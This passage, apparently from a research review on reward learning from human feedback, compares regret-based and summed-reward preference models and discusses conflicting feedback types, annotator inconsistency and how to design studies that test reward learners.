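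If V is the most reward the van can still earn from a given position, then in a game without chance events

regret = V(start) − (reward within the clip + V(end)).

Suppose two clips each cost $2, but the van drives two steps towards its destination in the first and two steps away from it in the second. The summed-reward model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so at a β of 1 the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

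On answers held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual answer. Even the regret model predicts individual answers poorly, partly because participants could call two clips equally good.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, it learns each action's "optimal advantage", which measures how far the action falls short of the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this mismatch. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) investigates getting people to answer in the way the learner's model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people.

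Comparisons can also depend on what people think the agent can do. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), someone who overestimates an agent's skill may prefer a risky action it can't carry out. In the merging example, a driver may merge fast because they trust their own driving, but prefer cautious merges on screen because they doubt the car's. An oracle with one reward and no beliefs about skill would never produce this conflict.

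### Several feedback types from the same people

To observe such conflicts, researchers need more than one feedback type from each person. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) describes a study close to the merging example. Participants drove on rural roads in a high-fidelity simulator, then rode in automated cars with four driving styles, one of which imitated their own. The 32 who finished (ten others dropped out with motion sickness) generally preferred a more passive style, and the study did not confirm that people prefer to be driven as they drive. This agrees with the overall result of Basu and colleagues, who had about half as many participants. Haselberger and colleagues did not train a reward learner, but they published the driving data and questionnaire answers, which others could use to train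 one.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared choices with written instructions. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then described their preferences in a prompt for an AI agent. An agent that saw only the choices correctly predicted 74% of the same person's later choices, one that saw only the prompt predicted 71%, and one that saw neither predicted 65%.

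The two agents' predictions conflicted in 25% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28% with GPT-5.4. When an agent received both sources, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of its conflicts, and GPT did so in 49% of its own. So the models weighted the two sources differently, although nobody had specified weights for them.

Robotics studies usually rule out this kind of conflict by giving participants a goal. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people corrected a robot arm in words, but the researchers had assigned the preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants a trajectory that satisfied it. The instructions in *CRED* (2026) also define the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues' seven-person study and Palan and colleagues' Fetch robot study each collected demonstrations and comparisons from the same people,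 but told them what to aim for. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares the effort the two feedback types require using separate groups of 12, so it cannot show whether any one person's answers conflict.

### What an adequate test would contain

A test of how reward learners handle conflicting feedback needs the same participants to give every feedback type. With separate groups, differences between people can look like differences between feedback types. For example, in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme scores from 10% to 81%.

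The instructions participants receive can also affect how they demonstrate a task. *Showing versus Doing* describes an experiment in which some participants earned a bonus for reaching a goal and others for helping a partner work out where it was from their moves. The second group took routes that made the goal easier to recognise. A driver teaching a car may also drive differently from one just getting home, so researchers should record whether they asked participants to teach the task or only to do it.

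Researchers should report how often the feedback formats conflict and how often people change their answers when asked to make the same judgement again. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their comparisons of language model answers after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. Agreement was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones. The overall rate of 68% is what we would expect if each judgement matched a stable preference 80% of the time, with independent errors (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

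Two formats of that reliability would therefore disagree in 32% of cases without any systematic conflict. Bansal and colleagues found that human ratings and comparisons favoured different answers in 34% of the cases where neither was a tie. The tasks differ, but a rate so close to 32% is weak evidence that the format changed anyone's preference. A study needs about 360 independent judgements of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a significant difference between a disagreement rate of 42% and a baseline of 32%.

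*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that this background inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no separate group of bad ones, so excluding a few careless people won't remove it. A rating that is inconsistent with an oracle isn't necessarily an error, either. In the user study by Kharyal and colleagues, people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns.

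### Why an independent criterion is hard to obtain

The test also needs a measure of what each participant wants that doesn't come from the feedback under test. If researchers assign each participant a reward, they know the correct answer, but the assigned reward replaces the participant's own wishes, which may be why the feedback conflicts.

Using participants' later choices as the benchmark preserves their wishes. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants about this use, so that nobody would try to match their earlier answers. But a benchmark made of lottery choices may favour earlier lottery choices over a written prompt, because any habit that affects how people choose affects both sets of choices. Choosing η by predictive accuracy has the same problem. Ellis and Huang note that if stated and revealed preferences differ because of a bias, such as one towards immediate rewards, it may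 be unclear what the person truly prefers.

One solution is to base the criterion on how people will use the system. A self-driving car will carry the driver as a passenger, so the driver could ride in each learner's car several times and then choose one for future trips. This choice would still depend on how much the driver trusts the car at the time. Someone who prefers cautious merges in the first week may prefer faster ones after a month of safe rides.
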